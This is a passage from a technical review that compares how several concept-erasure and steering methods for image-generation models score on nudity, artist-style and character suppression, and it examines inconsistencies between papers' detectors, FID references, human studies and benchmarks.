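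Which method works best can depend more on the image model than on the concept being suppressed. On FLUX.1-dev, TraSCE suppresses nudity far better than the weight edits that Jain and colleagues tested. On SDXL-Turbo, Concept Acupuncturist performs best overall, but only one of its competitors works at inference time. Testing RASteer or CASteer directly against Concept Acupuncturist on SDXL-Turbo would be especially useful, because neither steering method needs classifier-free guidance.

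## Checks by human judges and other research teams

Most of the scores behind these recommendations come from a method's own developers or from a competing team. Measurements of the same method by other teams show how much its score depends on who tests it. Human judges can show whether a detector's results match what people see.

### Nudity counts in two papers

Gaintseva and colleagues, who developed CASteer, and Wu and colleagues, who developed RASteer, both counted exposed body parts in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the I2P prompts.

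| Method | CASteer paper | RASteer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 646 | 612 |
| ESD-x | 312 | 274 |
| UCE | 182 | 130 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 113 |
| MACE | 109 | 100 |
| RECE | 66 | 83 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 372 |
| CASteer | 7 | 24 |

Most rows agree fairly well between the two papers, but SAeUron's count is about twenty times as high in the RASteer paper. SAeUron leaves more than four times as many detections as RECE in that paper, but about a quarter as many in the other.

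A different NudeNet version, threshold or set of prompts should have changed the other rows too, but the unmodified model's count differs by only 5 per cent, and the counts for ESD-u and MACE by less than 10 per cent. The base model is also the same. The remaining explanation is a difference in how each team set up SAeUron.

Wu and colleagues ran every competing method from its official code or released weights with default settings. Those settings are a poor fit for SAeUron, which, as Xiahou and colleagues point out, focuses on objects and artistic styles, not safety. To suppress nudity with it, an operator has to find suitable features and choose a multiplier. The count of 372 is therefore a fair estimate of what an operator gets without tuning. The count of 18 may be closer to what the method can do after tuning, but confirming that would require testing a range of multipliers on the same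 prompts.

CASteer's increase from 7 to 24 detections is easier to accept. Both teams found four exposed female breasts, and seven of the 17 extra detections are male genitals. Different random seeds or prompt pairs could produce a change of this size. CASteer removes at least 96 per cent of the detections in either paper, so both support its main result. Its lead over RECE, however, shrinks from about nine times to three and a half. An outside test of RASteer might also raise its count of 13.

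Two implementations of the same rule can also give different results within one paper. Wu and colleagues' classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 51.7 per cent of images from RASteer without its retain subspace and in 33.3 per cent of images from CASteer's own code. For Snoopy, the order was reversed. The percentages move in steps of about 0.4, which suggests 240 images per concept, so the Van Gogh gap is about 44 images and is very unlikely to be chance. The choice of implementation also affects how much the retain subspace seems to contribute. Full RASteer scores 32.9 per cent for Van Gogh, which is 19 points better than the version without the subspace but almost the same as CASteer's code.

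### What the FID reference can explain

In a third test, by Xiahou and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron removed its targets from 97.4 per cent of images, with an average FID of 267. It removed nudity from every image, but with an FID of 310. The FID for nudity was only 17.5 in Wu and colleagues' test and 14.4 in Gaintseva and colleagues'.

The teams did not all measure FID against the same images. Gaintseva and colleagues use COCO photographs, against which the unmodified model scores 14.04. The other two teams use the unmodified model's images, so the choice of reference can't explain the difference between 17.5 and 310. Xiahou and colleagues generated only one image per prompt on this model, and so small a sample probably raised every FID in their table. But SAeUron's FID for nudity is three times UCE's in that table and a quarter of UCE's in Wu and colleagues' table.

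Different multipliers could explain all three results if Xiahou and colleagues used one that was too strong, Wu and colleagues one that was too weak, and Gaintseva and colleagues one that was about right. This remains a guess, because Xiahou and colleagues don't state their multiplier.

UCE's FID for nudity also varies, from 14.07 in the CASteer paper to 72.0 in the RASteer paper, and here some mathematics helps. The square root of FID is a true distance between the two fitted distributions, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If UCE's images and the unmodified model's images both lie about 14 from the same photographs, then

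$$\sqrt{\text{FID}(\text{UCE},\text{unmodified})}\le\sqrt{14.07}+\sqrt{14.04}\approx7.50,$$

and the FID between them can be at most about 56. A value of 72 is too high for a change of reference alone, although a smaller sample could have raised it. The CLIP score needs no reference images, and it fell by 0.5 points with UCE in the CASteer paper and by 3.2 in the RASteer paper. The two teams therefore probably tested UCE edits of different strength. This would also explain why Wu and colleagues found fewer nudity detections with UCE.

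### SAFREE's changing scores

GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh's style in 35 per cent of images after SAFREE was used to suppress it, according to the CASteer paper. Jain and colleagues, who developed TraSCE, reported 52.6 per cent. These percentages probably represent 7 of 20 images and 10 of 19. With samples that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

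The results for Kelly McKernan's style differ in the opposite direction, and chance is a less convincing explanation for them.

| Kelly McKernan's style recognised | CASteer paper | TraSCE paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 80% | 70% |
| UCE | 80% | 55% |
| RECE | 55% | 30% |
| SAFREE | 40% | 10% |

All four percentages are lower in the TraSCE paper. GPT-4o also recognised the other contemporary artists less often there, in 67 per cent of the unmodified model's images instead of 83. It seems to have judged more strictly in that test, perhaps because the model version or instructions differed. The three methods rank in the same order in both papers, for Van Gogh as well as McKernan, which makes the order more trustworthy than any single percentage.

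The CASteer paper's figures for SAFREE and McKernan match those Yoon and colleagues published for their own method, so Gaintseva and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the table compares the developers' own measurements with results from an outside re-run.

Jain and colleagues also report that they couldn't reproduce the full results table in the SAFREE paper. They mention that the SAFREE and RECE papers used different versions of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts because the original sets were not yet available. Yet the two teams nearly agree on P4D, where SAFREE's attack success rate was 38.4 per cent in its own paper and 40.8 per cent in the re-run. The large gap is on MMA-Diffusion, where the rate was 58.5 per cent in the SAFREE paper and 36.4 per cent in the re-run. Jain and colleagues mention no change of version for that set. Detector settings might explain the gap. Bias against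 a competitor is an unlikely cause, since the lower rate in the re-run makes SAFREE look better.

### Different measures within one table

In their main table for nudity, Jain and colleagues used two versions of the NudeNet detector. For Ring-A-Bell they used version 2 and counted female breasts, the anus and the genitals of either sex. For MMA-Diffusion, P4D and UnLearnDiffAtk they used version 3.4 and also counted buttocks and male chests. A picture of a bare-chested man would therefore count as a successful attack for MMA-Diffusion but not for Ring-A-Bell.

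This may partly explain why 16.6 per cent of MMA-Diffusion attacks succeed against TraSCE but only 2.1 per cent of the short Ring-A-Bell ones do. It can't be the whole reason, because TraSCE does well on P4D and UnLearnDiffAtk with the broader list.

Some of the Ring-A-Bell scores also come from another team. Jain and colleagues took the scores for the unmodified model, ESD, Concept Ablation (another fine-tuning method), Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompting from the Ring-A-Bell paper. They re-ran negative prompting to check that they could reproduce the paper's result, and ran the remaining methods themselves.

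Two appendix tables in the same paper also swap the labels for the long prompts (K77) and the short ones (K16). The swap doesn't affect averages over the three sets, but it makes negative prompting look about twice as safe on short prompts, with a K16 figure of 17.89 per cent in the appendix instead of the main table's 34.74.

### Human judgements of Van Gogh's style

Jain and colleagues asked 23 people to compare pictures for eight prompts. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated a reference picture in Van Gogh's style, and TraSCE, Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD each generated an alternative. Participants chose the alternative that least resembled Van Gogh's style while still following the prompt, and then the one with the best image quality.

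| Method | Votes for least like Van Gogh | Prompts won | Votes for best quality | Prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraSCE | 45.6% | 5 of 8 | 50.5% | 8 of 8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 36.4% | 3 of 8 | 16.3% | 0 of 8 |
| ESD | 17.9% | 0 of 8 | 33.2% | 0 of 8 |

The result for quality is convincing, because TraSCE won on every prompt. The result for removal is weaker, because TraSCE's lead over Safe Latent Diffusion is about 17 of 184 votes, and a fair coin tossed eight times would come up heads at least five times in more than a third of cases. The study supports the claim that TraSCE removes the style better than ESD, but it doesn't show a clear difference between TraSCE and Safe Latent Diffusion.

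Participants also had to pick a winner even if all three pictures still looked like Van Goghs, so the votes don't measure how often the style disappeared. The study left out plain negative prompting, which would have been the most informative comparison for TraSCE.

### Human judgements of Mickey and Snoopy

Gaintseva and colleagues ran four small studies. Two compared CASteer with SPM, a method that trains a small adapter for each concept and activates it according to the prompt. Participants saw one picture from each method and chose the one that showed less of Mickey Mouse, or answered that both methods had removed him completely.

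With prompts that named Mickey, the judges chose CASteer's picture in 58.4 per cent of 185 judgements and SPM's in 4.9 per cent, and answered "both" in the rest. With indirect prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland", CASteer's share rose to 84.3 per cent. This supports the claim that steering activations can suppress a character whom the prompt doesn't name. However, the judges weren't asked about quality, and a ruined picture would also contain less Mickey.

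The other two studies suppressed Snoopy and added Receler to the comparison. Participants marked the pictures that no longer showed Snoopy. They also ranked pictures of Mickey by how much of him remained, where 1 meant the most.

| Method | Pictures still showing Snoopy | Average rank for keeping Mickey |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 44.4% | 1.05 |
| CASteer | 3.3% | 2.22 |
| Receler | 0% | 2.73 |

CASteer falls between the other two on both measures. Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that it is the more reliable choice overall, which is reasonable for an operator who can't accept Snoopy in almost half the pictures. Someone who cares more about Mickey might still prefer SPM. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but at 20 pairs per person, 185 judgements would take only nine or ten people.

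These studies also help interpret the automatic scores. Snoopy's CLIP score was 78.5 for the unmodified model, 60.9 for SPM and between 45.7 and 49.1 for the tested versions of CASteer and Receler. People therefore seem to see Snoopy rarely when the score is in the high forties, but often when it is about 60.

Wu and colleagues' CLIP-based classifier detected Snoopy much more often, in at least 35.0 per cent of CASteer's images and 77.5 per cent of SPM's. The two teams generated different pictures, so the detectors may not be the only cause of the difference. But a classifier that has to choose the closest name from a list might label any white cartoon dog as Snoopy. If so, people would see Snoopy in fewer of RASteer's images than the 10.8 per cent that the classifier labelled as Snoopy.

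Neither team asked people to judge nudity, although most of the safety claims depend on it.

### Where automatic detectors fail

Jain and colleagues point out that the image classifier in their object tests tends to label aerial scenes as parachutes even when no parachute is clearly visible. The classifier also recognised a cassette player in only 15.6 per cent of the images the unmodified model generated when prompted for one, compared with 99.6 per cent for French horns. Suppression can't lower the cassette player score by much, so a score of zero there is weaker evidence that suppression worked than a zero for French horns.

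Vision-language models make mistakes as well. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, show such a model a few examples of a concept and then ask it to reason about whether a new picture contains it. Their main detector was right for 83.2 per cent of cartoon characters and 82.5 per cent of artistic styles. Suppose that it is right 83 per cent of the time both for pictures with the concept and for pictures without it. If the concept really appears in a share $t$ of the images, the detector will report

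$$0.83\,t+0.17\,(1-t)=0.17+0.66\,t .$$

A method that removed the concept from every image would still score 17 per cent, and a true difference of 10 points between two methods would be measured as 6.6. Large differences would remain visible, but the reported percentages would be inaccurate.

Xiahou and colleagues accept that classifiers can disagree with human perception, and they propose looking inside the model instead. Their Feature Overlap score uses a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 most active features before and after an edit. If $r_c$ is the share of features that stay on the list for prompts with the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ the share for prompts without it, the score is

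$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}.$$

A perfect edit would score 1, while an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, as would one that replaced every feature for every prompt. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean that an edit was either useless or destructive. Xiahou and colleagues attribute UCE's score of 0.57 to an edit that does little, and ConceptPrune's score of 0.58 to damage to unrelated features.

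Xiahou and colleagues' own method, Concept Acupuncturist, averaged 0.90 on the internal score, but it trains the model to reproduce changes in the kind of feature the score measures, and they acknowledge that the score may favour such methods. For parachutes, ESD scored 0.93 and Concept Acupuncturist 0.85, even though ESD's pictures were abstract and cartoon-like. These flawed pictures therefore scored highly on both the internal measure and the classifier. Xiahou and colleagues don't apply the internal score to inference-time methods.

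### Independent benchmarks

Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on 33 concepts, and none did best on every criterion. Safe Latent Diffusion was the only inference-time method among them, so the results don't show how TraSCE, SAFREE or activation steering would rank.

The design addresses several of the problems above. Moon and colleagues test removal with about 10,000 prompts per concept, while the papers that introduced the other six methods used between 1 and 50 for concepts other than nudity. They report FID against both real photographs and the original model's images. To find collateral damage, they check whether the model can still draw the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP. This is harder for a method's developers to prepare for than a list of retained concepts they chose themselves. Moon and colleagues also translate prompts into five other languages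 and check that the picture still contains everything else the prompt mentions.

Jain and colleagues took their koala and Sun examples from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, a 2025 study by Amara and colleagues, which they cite for the criticism that erasing a concept often degrades related concepts. Although there are only two examples, taking them from another team reduces the risk that they were chosen to make the results look good.

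*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) argues that flaws in how researchers define and measure removal seriously undermine the reliability of past conclusions. It introduces the EvalIGMU benchmark, which measures removal with newly trained detectors. Xiahou and colleagues used the benchmark's prompts and detectors for their main comparison, in which Concept Acupuncturist beat SAeUron. But Renyang Liu is an author of both the benchmark and Concept Acupuncturist, so the comparison is less independent than the use of a published benchmark suggests.

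*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest coverage of inference-time methods. Its software runs twelve methods through the same pipeline, including Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE, TraSCE, Concept Steerers and SAeUron, and a public leaderboard compares all twelve on nudity. All use Stable Diffusion 1.4 except Safe Latent Diffusion, which runs on a variant fine-tuned for safety, so its score partly reflects a different model. CASteer and RASteer are not among the twelve.

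A shared pipeline removes differences in detectors, prompts and FID references, but the results still depend on the choice of settings. The software's defaults follow common conventions or each method's original paper, which could again put SAeUron at a disadvantage on nudity. Mansi and colleagues record the full settings of every run, so another team could repeat the SAeUron test with a different multiplier and see how much of the gap between 18 and 372 detections the multiplier explains.
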